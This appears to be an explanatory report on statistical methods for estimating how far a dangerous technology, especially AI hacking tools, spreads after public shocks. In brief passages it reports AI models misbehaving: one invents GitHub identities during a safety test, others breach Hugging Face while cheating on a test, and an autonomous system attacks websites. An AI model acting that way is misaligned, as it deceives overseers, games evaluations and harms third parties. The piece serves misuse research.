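The number of users is a poor measure of danger if each user becomes more capable. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* (2026) reports a claim by Anthropic's researchers that, with Mythos Preview, one person without specialised expertise can do in an afternoon the kind of work that used to take days or weeks per target. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a tool and each carries out two attacks a year. If a better model lets each of them carry out 20, the number of attacks rises tenfold with no change in the number of users.

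Anthropic sells the model, and its tests had no active defenders. Novices in the Cambridge forum study were still getting little out of AI in 2026. Capability per user has probably risen much faster for some people than for others, so a researcher can't correct for the increase by applying the same factor to every user.

### When the users are not people

Software agents can open accounts, download files and publish code, so a rise in any of these doesn't necessarily mean that new people are involved. People deliberately signed up swarms of agents on Moltbook, but Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that a later Anthropic model invented identities on GitHub during a safety test. A count of newly active contributors that week would have included those identities.

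AI-generated material also clutters the public sources where researchers look for signs of attackers' skill. VulnCheck, a security company, reviews public code presented as a way to exploit a vulnerability. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company had reviewed 87 per cent as many items as in all of 2025, a pace about 40 per cent faster. But VulnCheck most often rejected GitHub projects because they contained no exploit code, and many of the projects held only AI-written descriptions or placeholders. Fakes are now common whenever a vulnerability becomes famous, so public exploit code is least reliable as a sign of attackers' skill just after a public shock.

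### What the laboratories can see

AI companies hold the best records of how people use closed models. They can see accounts, payments and often the requests, while outsiders mostly see the companies' threat reports on misuse they have caught. As with NCMEC's figures, the totals depend partly on how hard the companies look for misuse.

Users can also move to models that a company cannot monitor. Suppose 1,000 people misuse AI, 900 of them through one laboratory's service, and the laboratory catches 10 per cent of those, or 90 accounts. A year later 2,000 people misuse AI, but only 600 of them use the service and the rest run open-weight models at home. At the same detection rate, the laboratory catches 60, so its reports show a fall of a third even though misuse has doubled. If it had raised its detection rate to 20 per cent, it would have caught 120 and reported an increase of a third.

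Detecting an AI-run attack can depend on luck. On 17 November 2026, Google published the first case it had observed of a system breaking into websites without a person directing it. Its researchers found the system because someone had left the server open to the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Some of the models it used ran on the operator's own computers, so no laboratory would have had account records for that part of the attack. Similar attacks may well have come earlier from servers whose owners were more careful.

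Even misuse of a closed model can be recorded under the wrong name. Criminals use stolen access to other people's AI accounts, so their activity appears in the laboratory's records as a paying customer's. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) mentions fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

Outsiders also find it hard to check what a laboratory does publish. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Reviewers had checked 1,900 and confirmed 91 per cent, but Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that the 1,900 were probably not a random sample. The confirmation rate for the other 21,119 might be much lower. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities found by its models to the software's maintainers, and knew of fixes for 629.

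### Overlapping events in 2026

The study of deepfake forums followed activity for 23 weeks after its event. A study of the same length that began on 16 July 2026, when the model library Hugging Face disclosed a breach of its systems, would run until 23 December and include at least these events:

| Week | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 2 | 24 July | ARC Prize, a benchmark organisation, publishes scores for Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5 |
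| 8 | 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| 10 | 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 14–15 | Late October | Alarm spreads over two flaws in PHP, software that runs many websites |
| 18 | 13 November | The FBI issues an alert about a free AI hacking kit |
| 18 | 17 November | Google reports the autonomous attack system |

Suppose the breach had no effect on weekly downloads of some AI hacking tool, but each of the three model releases permanently added 100 downloads a week. Based on the weeks in the table, the releases would raise downloads for 22, 16 and 14 of the 23 weeks, adding 5,200 in total. The average gap would be 5,200 / 23, or about 226 downloads a week, and a researcher who considered only the breach would attribute the whole gap to it.

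A window short enough to avoid all the releases would cover only the first eight days, when curiosity is likely to be strongest. The starting date is also debatable, because OpenAI did not report until late July that its own models had carried out the breach while trying to cheat on a test. The part of the story most likely to interest would-be attackers therefore came out at about the same time as Claude Opus 5.

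The FBI's alert may be a different kind of event. It named a tool that attackers were already using, much as American officials had once named the weapons they feared, and some readers may have first learned of the tool from the alert.

### Attacks since Mythos Preview

Several organisations have compared attacks in 2026 with earlier figures. The studies below counted vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. None counted searches, downloads or users, and none tried to isolate the effect of Mythos Preview or the July breach.

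The largest increase is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), and the smallest is in Garrity's analysis of VulnCheck's data, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026).

| Study | What it counted | Earlier period | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 10.5 (all of 2025) | 18 (January–August) | +71% |
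| Google | Zero-days per month | 8 (all of 2025) | 11 (January–August) | +38% |
| Garrity | Exploited vulnerabilities per half-year | About 450 (July–December 2025) | 495 (January–June) | +10% |

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Much of the rise in zero-days comes from one month. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 in August, which leaves an average of about 9.4 for the other seven months. According to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Google cautions that monthly counts this small can change with software makers' publishing schedules or a single attacker's campaign.

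Garrity's figures are a weak test of Mythos Preview in particular, because only 12 of the 26 weeks came after its announcement and attackers often exploit a vulnerability months or years after its disclosure. He separately counted about 200 vulnerabilities exploited within 31 days of publication, in line with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Disclosures rose by 45 per cent over the previous half-year, so the share that attackers exploited fell.

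The number of organisations reporting attacks changes too. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) quotes VulnCheck as saying that CrowdSec, a security company, became a new source during 2025. In the first half of 2026, CrowdSec was the first to report 64 of the 495 exploited vulnerabilities. Other sources might have reported some of these later, but comparisons with years before 2025 will partly reflect better reporting.

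Of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers credited to AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent, which is close to the rate for all vulnerabilities. Garrity concludes that the data so far do not support the more alarming claims. However, this comparison is based on who found each vulnerability, and attackers could also use AI to exploit vulnerabilities that people found. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google also believes public records miss many AI discoveries, because these discoveries have no standard label and cloud companies often fix such problems without publishing them.

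Counts of attempted attacks would be a poor substitute. During the October alarm over PHP, decoy servers and other sensors run by one research group recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, or about 80 per address. Some of the addresses may have belonged to researchers testing whether the attack worked. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that nobody had yet confirmed widespread successful attacks.

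### Where comparisons are still possible

AI companies and governments don't always give everyone access at the same time, so researchers can compare people who have access with people who don't. Italy's ban on ChatGPT left 24 other EU countries as possible comparisons, and Change.org's regional launch of its writing tool left Australia. A worldwide shutdown is less useful because no country keeps access. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that Anthropic disabled a model called Fable 5 worldwide after a US directive. Researchers could still compare the model's former users with people who relied on other companies' models.

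The first organisations officially got access to Mythos Preview, a restricted release, in April 2026, and OpenAI started a similar programme on 7 May. Researchers could also compare vulnerability disclosures from organisations that joined in April, joined later or never joined.

Epoch's figures allow a rough version of this. Its 21 major organisations include several of Anthropic's partners, such as Microsoft, Google and Apple. All organisations together disclosed 2,035 serious vulnerabilities in January and 5,422 in July. The 21 never disclosed more than about 490 a month before the announcement, so the others disclosed at least 1,545 in January. In July, the 21 disclosed 2,500 and the others about 2,900. Disclosures rose at least fivefold among the 21 and less than doubled among the rest.

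One would expect this if early access mattered, and a general burst of interest in finding bugs can't easily explain so large a difference. But Anthropic presumably chose partners with widely used software and large security teams, and such organisations might have moved faster anyway. Some of the 21 were not partners. The model also found vulnerabilities in open-source code that other organisations use, which would raise disclosures in the comparison group and make the measured difference too small. The ratios are approximate because Epoch's two datasets date from different months and Epoch revises past counts.

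Researchers can also compare types of attack. Google suggests that AI helps attackers most with vulnerabilities that software makers have already published. If Google's total of exploited vulnerabilities includes zero-days, the others nearly tripled, from about 2.5 a month in 2025 to 7 a month in 2026, while zero-days rose by 38 per cent. This fits Google's suggestion, but disclosures also doubled between January and August, so attackers had many more published vulnerabilities to choose from.

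Open-weight models offer fewer comparisons of this sort, because a developer can't release the files to selected organisations first and expect them to stay there. Differences in access have to come from users' circumstances, such as the price of suitable hardware or a country blocking the download site.

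## How can weak proxies be combined and checked?

When a worldwide release leaves no unaffected group to compare with, researchers often collect more proxies instead. These proxies may not be independent evidence that a technology is spreading. For example, a single television report could cause searches, downloads and forum posts to triple in the same week.

How much another proxy adds depends on whether its errors have the same cause as the others'. Suppose each proxy gives an estimate of growth that is typically 40 per cent too high or too low. If a researcher averages k of them, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is:

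40% × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

If four proxies each have a typical error of 40 per cent and their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), averaging them reduces the typical error to 20 per cent. If news coverage causes most of the error in all four, ρ might be 0.8, and the average would still typically be off by 37 per cent. Adding a thousand more proxies of the same kind would only reduce that to 36 per cent.

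It helps to combine proxies that news affects differently. After the December 2022 takedown of denial-of-service sites, decoy servers recorded attacks regardless of news coverage, while the services' own totals depended on the operators' honesty. Agreement between those two counts is stronger evidence than agreement between four search terms, although Christmas could have lowered all of these measures.

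### Bounding curiosity with a negative control

A negative control is a series that responds to the same disturbance as the proxy but not to the target quantity. For example, a researcher might measure curiosity after an attack using searches for the attacker's name, because nobody needs the name to acquire the weapon.

Take P = bD + A with the index at 80 and b at 0.02, and suppose that searches for the attacker's name rise by 100 points. In earlier news stories about weapons that nobody could yet obtain, a rise of that size came with 30 to 50 extra points in searches for the weapon itself. If the same relationship holds now, curiosity accounts for 30 to 50 of the 80 points, and the number of new holders a week lies between these two values:

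(80 − 50) / 0.02 = 1,500

(80 − 30) / 0.02 = 2,500

Without the control, the estimate could have been anywhere from 0 to 4,000 new holders a week. If the index was 20 before the attack and none of it reflected curiosity, there were 1,000 new holders a week then, so the control also rules out the possibility that the rate stayed the same.

This conclusion still depends on b. If b could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.04, the range widens to between 750 and 5,000, and the number of new holders might have fallen. The control can also mislead. Some buyers will look up the attacker too, so the researcher subtracts too much, but this weapon may also arouse more curiosity per headline than the earlier ones did, which would make the subtraction too small.

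### Matching names on two lists

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a hidden group from the overlap between two incomplete lists. It resembles the multiplier method, but a second list takes the place of the survey. Suppose police files name 200 holders of a banned device, a seller's leaked customer records name 150, and 30 people appear in both. The police have therefore found 30 of the seller's 150 customers, or 20 per cent. If they have found 20 per cent of all holders as well, the total is 200 / 0.2 = 1,000. In general:

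N = (people on list 1 × people on list 2) / people on both

Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain by nearly 30 per cent in either direction. Dependence between the lists can cause larger errors. If the police used the seller's records to find some of their suspects, the overlap might be 60 instead of 30, and the estimate would drop to 500 although there are still 1,000 holders. If people instead stop buying once the police know about them, the overlap might be only 15, and the estimate would rise to 2,000.

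A third list can reveal whether the first two are dependent. Suppose a forum's membership records identify 400 holders, of whom 80 are in the police files and 60 in the seller's. If those two lists were independent, about 80 × 60 / 400 = 12 forum members would be on both. If 24 are, the overlap is twice what independence would produce. Halving the overlap of 60 between the full police and seller lists brings the estimate back to 1,000. This correction assumes that the two lists are as strongly dependent among other holders as among forum members.

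The method also assumes that the group stays the same while the lists grow, but a public shock may bring in new holders every week. It needs correct matches between lists, and people who hide their use tend to have several names. If a researcher recognises only 20 of the 30 people who appear on both lists, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500. However many lists the researcher has, the total leaves out people who could never appear on any of them, such as someone who runs a copied model at home and tells nobody.

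If 30 of the 350 entries on the lists are duplicates, there are at least 320 holders, whether or not the lists are independent.

### Asking people without learning their answers

A list experiment lets people admit to something without the researcher learning who did. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups and asks each person how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. One group sees only harmless statements, and the other sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.10 and 2.18, the difference of 0.08 implies that the sensitive statement is true of 8 per cent of people.

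The harmless statements make this estimate imprecise, because the number that apply varies from person to person. Suppose the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 1,000 people. The standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or 4.5 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 17 per cent. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side would take about 19,000 people in each group. A direct question to 1,000 people would have a margin of error of 1.7 points, but some of them might lie.

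A list experiment also needs people to count truthfully, and to answer the harmless statements as they would have without the sensitive one. Someone for whom every statement is true loses the protection, because the highest possible count reveals that the sensitive statement is true. *Nothing but the truth*, a study of list experiments on health behaviour, notes a continuing debate about whether they give reliable estimates.

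Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used a list experiment to study concealed AI use. They recruited 2,500 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3 per cent said yes. The other 1,996 each counted the true statements on two lists, one of which included the sensitive statement. Each person was therefore in the control group for one list and the treatment group for the other, which makes better use of the sample than putting each person in only one group.

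The list estimate was 14.2 per cent, with a confidence interval of 9.7 to 18.7. The difference from the direct estimate could easily be due to chance. The interval was also wider than the one for the direct question, even though four times as many people answered the lists. Matching the precision of 504 direct answers would have taken about 5,200 list respondents.

The study also checked its list estimate against chat histories. In separate samples, 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly had given the researchers their chat histories and records of completed Prolific studies. A language model looked for chats that overlapped with a Prolific study and had supplied an answer. It found at least one for 68.4 per cent of these people. In a follow-up to the survey, 63 per cent of respondents said they used ChatGPT weekly. If the same share of them had used it in a study, the true figure for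 the whole survey would be at least 43 per cent, three times the list estimate.

People may still be reluctant to admit it, but that is only one possible reason for the gap. The donors had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each, so one forgotten chat, or one mistake by the language model, could put someone in the 68.4 per cent. People may also not count looking up a single answer as "help". A list experiment can make people less afraid to admit something, but it can't make them remember it or define it as the researcher does.

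*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) proposes getting more information from the same respondents by also asking them directly about the behaviour. The researcher accepts open admissions and uses the lists only for people who say no. The admissions also allow a placebo test. Among people who openly admit the behaviour, adding the sensitive statement to the list should raise the average count by exactly one, and any other result suggests that people are miscounting or lying.

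No practical sample is large enough for a list experiment to measure very rare behaviour in people. Detecting a dangerous capability held by one person in a thousand, with a margin of error of the same size, would require more than seven million people in each group. *Hidden Topics* (2026), which uses list experiments to question AI models, points out that sample size is hardly a constraint there because a model can answer thousands of times.

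### Tying proxies to a survey

If a survey measures the target quantity in some years or places, researchers can use the survey to estimate b for each proxy instead of assuming a value. In the most developed example, RAND's *State-Level Estimates of Household Firearm Ownership* (Schell, Peterson and colleagues, 2020) estimated the share of adults in each US state who lived in a household with a gun, for every year from 1980 to 2016.

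One study of gun ownership used 51 national surveys, most of them too small to give reliable figures for a single state. It first applied a statistical model that fills gaps with information from similar people elsewhere, then weights the results to match each state's population. A second model combined these estimates with firearm suicides, hunting licences, *Guns & Ammo* subscriptions and background checks. This model treats the true ownership rate as an unobserved number that influences every measure, and estimates how closely each measure follows it.

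The estimates in *A spatiotemporal model of firearm ownership in the United States* (Barak-Ventura, Ruiz Marín and Porfiri, 2022) correlated strongly with each of the surveys, but this is a weak test because the model had used those surveys. *Geographic and Demographic Differences in the Proportion of Individuals Living in Households* (Morral, Smart and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test of a later RAND model, which used 713,458 survey answers and covers 1990 to 2018. Its estimates were generally within a few percentage points of the results from seven states' own surveys, which the model had not used.

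Morral and colleagues also tested the usual proxy for gun ownership, the share of suicides that involve a gun. It correlated strongly with their estimates (0.84), but when they converted it into an ownership rate, the rate was nearly 20 percentage points too low in states such as North Dakota and Wyoming, and over 10 points too high in others, including California and Florida. One possible reason is that most gun suicides involve handguns, so the proxy misses households that own only rifles. The real errors may be larger, because the model behind their estimates also used a smoothed version of the suicide share as an input, which would tend to bring the two measures closer together.

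The surveys also have errors. Rutgers Health's *People Are Falsely Denying Firearm Ownership* describes research suggesting that some gun owners, including some women, members of ethnic minorities and city dwellers, deny having a gun when researchers ask. If a shock leads more people from these groups to buy guns, a model that relies on surveys may miss many of the new owners.

These models are also too coarse to measure most shocks. Suppose that 59 per cent of the 3 million extra guns sold after Sandy Hook went to first-time buyers, the same share as in California, and that each of those buyers lived with one other adult in a home that had no gun before. About 3.5 million more adults, or 1.5 per cent of all adults, would then live in a home with a gun. But the interval around Morral and colleagues' national estimate for 2018 runs from 30 to 35 per cent, so an increase of that size could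 easily go unnoticed.

Guns bought by people who already own one don't change the measured share of households with guns. The Trace (2020), a news outlet that covers gun violence, gives this as a likely reason household ownership could fall over several decades while gun sales set records.

Barak-Ventura and colleagues tried to estimate gun ownership in each state every month. Their model uses the previous month's background checks and share of suicides involving a gun, among other things, and they fitted it to a Gallup poll taken each October. Gallup interviews at least 1,000 people nationwide, but in 2000 only one of them was in Wyoming. That person reported no gun, so the survey estimate for the state was zero. The researchers allowed for such small samples, but an October poll can't be used to check the model's results for the other eleven months. After a shooting, the model converts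 extra background checks into extra owners at the usual rate, although a shooting may change that rate.

Survey-based estimates also go out of date. *Association of veteran suicide risk with state-level firearm ownership rates* used 2016 ownership rates for 2017 to 2019, on the grounds that ownership changes slowly. That is reasonable for comparing states, but it leaves out any change a shock caused in those three years. RAND (2026) has since closed the programme behind the 2020 report. The later estimates end in 2018, so neither set covers the 2020 surge in gun buying.

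### When a proxy moves the wrong way

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, an early or convenient result that stands in for the one they care about. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, for example, are linked to a higher risk of death. In the 1980s doctors gave patients drugs to suppress these heartbeats, until a large trial found that more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that predicts the outcome, yet makes the outcome worse.

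A proxy that tracked hidden diffusion before a public shock can mislead afterward, because the shock can change how users behave. Suppose 1,000 people use a tool and write 500 posts a week asking for help with it, and that for two years the number of posts has risen and fallen with the number of users. Then the government bans the tool. The publicity brings the number of users to 1,500, but they become cautious and write only one post a week for every five users instead of one for every two. Weekly posts fall from 500 to 300 while the number of users rises by half. A researcher who relied on the two-year correlation would wrongly conclude that the ban had reduced use.

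A high correlation in ordinary weeks doesn't show that a proxy stays accurate after a shock, so researchers need to compare the proxy with the target quantity across several past shocks. They can roughly do this for gun searches by comparing them with background checks. With ten or more shocks, a researcher could estimate how large the errors usually are. For an illegal technology with no sales records, the researcher would have to use the error estimated for a legal one, which may attract a different kind of user.

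### Adjusting for hidden causes

A synthetic control relies on donors that rise and fall for the same underlying reasons as the affected series. But each donor also has random movements of its own, which distort the weights. *Theory for identification and Inference with Synthetic Controls* (2021) proposes a correction, proximal synthetic control, which uses series from outside the donor pool.

Here is a simplified example with one donor, which drops the rule that weights must add up to one. Demand for AI tools varies from week to week, and nobody can observe it directly. Each extra unit of demand adds two posts on the affected forum and one on the donor forum, so the correct weight is 2. Demand has a variance of 100 before the event, and random noise on the donor forum adds a variance of 25. The usual method, least squares, chooses this weight:

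(2 × 100) / (100 + 25) = 1.6

Noise in the donor makes the two forums look less closely related than they are, so the weight is too small. If demand then rises by 50 units for reasons unrelated to the event, the affected forum gains 100 posts. The synthetic control predicts a gain of only 80, so the event appears to have added 20 posts when it added none.

Now suppose that graphics card sales also rise by three for each unit of demand. The researcher calculates the covariance (the extent to which two series move together) between card sales and each forum before the event. It is 3 × 2 × 100 = 600 for the affected forum and 3 × 100 = 300 for the donor. Dividing 600 by 300 gives the correct weight of 2. The donor's noise doesn't affect this result because it is unrelated to card sales.

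This works only if the extra series is related to the two forums through demand alone. *Doubly Robust Proximal Synthetic Controls* (2022) states the general condition that, before the event, the extra proxies must be unrelated to both the affected series and the donors once the researcher has accounted for the hidden causes. If gaming news sent people to the affected forum and the card shops but not to the donor forum, the weight would be wrong again. The extra proxies must also respond to every hidden cause. If card sales barely followed demand, the researcher would be dividing one number close to zero by another, and the weight could take almost any value.

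The relationships also have to be stable over time, an assumption that *Non-parametric identifiability and sensitivity analysis of synthetic control models* (2023) calls invariance. Researchers can't fully verify any of these conditions, because they concern unobserved causes. But they can repeat the estimate with different extra proxies, and a large change in the result would be a warning.

The method still needs donors that the event did not affect, and it corrects only the counterfactual for forum posts, not the estimate of how many users wrote them.

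### A study of a future model release

Suppose researchers expect a developer to release an open-weight model with strong hacking skills within a year, and they want to know how many people will run it with its safeguards removed. They can do much of the work before the release, when nobody knows which result would attract more attention.

The first step is to define the target quantity as the number of people who get an altered copy of the model working in the first eight weeks, minus the number who would have got a similar model working anyway. A vague target such as "use" would allow very different answers. For example, in Sehgal and colleagues' records, 68 per cent of people had used ChatGPT in a study, but 1 per cent of completed studies involved it, and 5 per cent of the people accounted for 64 per cent of those cases.

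The researchers also settle the search terms in advance. They don't yet know the model's name, so they write a rule for the terms, such as combining the developer's official name for the model with a set list of words for altered versions. Another rule shortens the study if a comparable model comes out within the eight weeks.

The researchers start archiving data immediately, because Google and Hugging Face display some figures for only a few days or weeks. They also run placebo tests on 19 earlier dates without a major release, the fewest that allow a p-value as low as 0.05. As a negative control, they use past releases of popular models that were weak at hacking, since these drew attention without offering the capability being studied.

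After the release, a language model sorts 50,000 forum posts and marks 5,000 as requests for help with an altered copy. The researchers read a random 200 of the marked posts and find that 150 are genuine, which implies 3,750 genuine requests among the 5,000. They also read 1,000 of the 45,000 rejected posts and find 10 requests that the model missed, which implies another 450 and brings the corrected count to 4,200. They couldn't have estimated the missed requests by checking only the marked posts. Sehgal and colleagues checked all 73 cases in which their language model had reported a ban on AI use and confirmed 61, but they could not say how many bans it had overlooked.

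The host of the model files then provides weekly totals of distinct downloaders, after removing automated requests according to a published rule. The researchers ask the host to invite a random sample of downloaders to an anonymous survey about whether the model worked and how often they posted about it. All the figures in this example are invented:

| Quantity over eight weeks | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
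| People who downloaded an altered copy | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| People who would have downloaded a similar model anyway | 24,000 | 20,000 |
| Extra downloaders | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| Share who got it working | 20% | 40% |
| Extra working users | 1,200 | 8,000 |

The forum posts give another estimate. If the earlier trend predicted 1,800 requests for help, there were 2,400 more than expected. At 0.4 to 1.2 of these posts per new user, that would mean 2,000 to 6,000 new users.

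Both estimates use the same survey, so their errors are related. Enthusiasts are probably more likely to answer, so the survey would overstate both the share of people who got the model working and how often a typical user posts. The first error would make the download estimate too high, and the second would make the forum estimate too low. A badly skewed survey would therefore tend to push the two ranges apart, so the fact that they overlap is some evidence against a large skew.

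The researchers should publish both ranges, with the assumptions behind each. They could add that 2,000 to 6,000 fits all the evidence, but the wider range is safer for anyone who distrusts the forum figures. Neither range includes people who got their copy from a friend or another site, and neither shows how many users did harm.

### The costs of watching

The methods differ greatly in how much they intrude on people. A host can report weekly downloads to the nearest hundred without identifying anyone, and the rounding would make no difference to a study of 30,000 people. Capture-recapture needs names or other identifiers, so it creates the kind of list that holders fear. A court can order researchers to hand over such a list, a risk they avoid if they never make one. Barak-Ventura and colleagues note that strong opposition to linking guns with their owners is one reason American researchers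 rely on anonymous surveys.

Sehgal and colleagues collected donated records with a university review board's approval and the participants' informed consent. Their second consent form mentioned linking answers to "prior research records" but did not name the ChatGPT histories that people had donated earlier. A more explicit form might have discouraged the people with most to hide. Even with the vaguer wording, only 425 of the 767 people who had donated a chat history also sent their Prolific records. Criminals would presumably be much less willing, so donated records are better suited to counting embarrassing uses of AI than dangerous ones.

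Monitoring can also distort the count. If users learn that a host is counting downloads for a study of misuse, some will get their copies elsewhere, and the count will fall even if use hasn't changed. A credible promise to keep only totals protects users and gives them less reason to leave, which helps keep the count accurate.

Publishing a report that thousands of people now use a particular hacking tool also advertises the tool. Researchers can leave out its name, as the deepfake study did with two websites, and deposit their search terms with a journal instead of posting them publicly. This makes the work harder for outsiders to check, so other researchers should be able to apply for access to the deposited terms. There is little reason for secrecy once the FBI has named a tool in a public alert. But if an obscure tool has a few dozen users, a published count could easily attract more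 people than that, and researchers would do better to report the tool privately to those who can fix the vulnerabilities it exploits.
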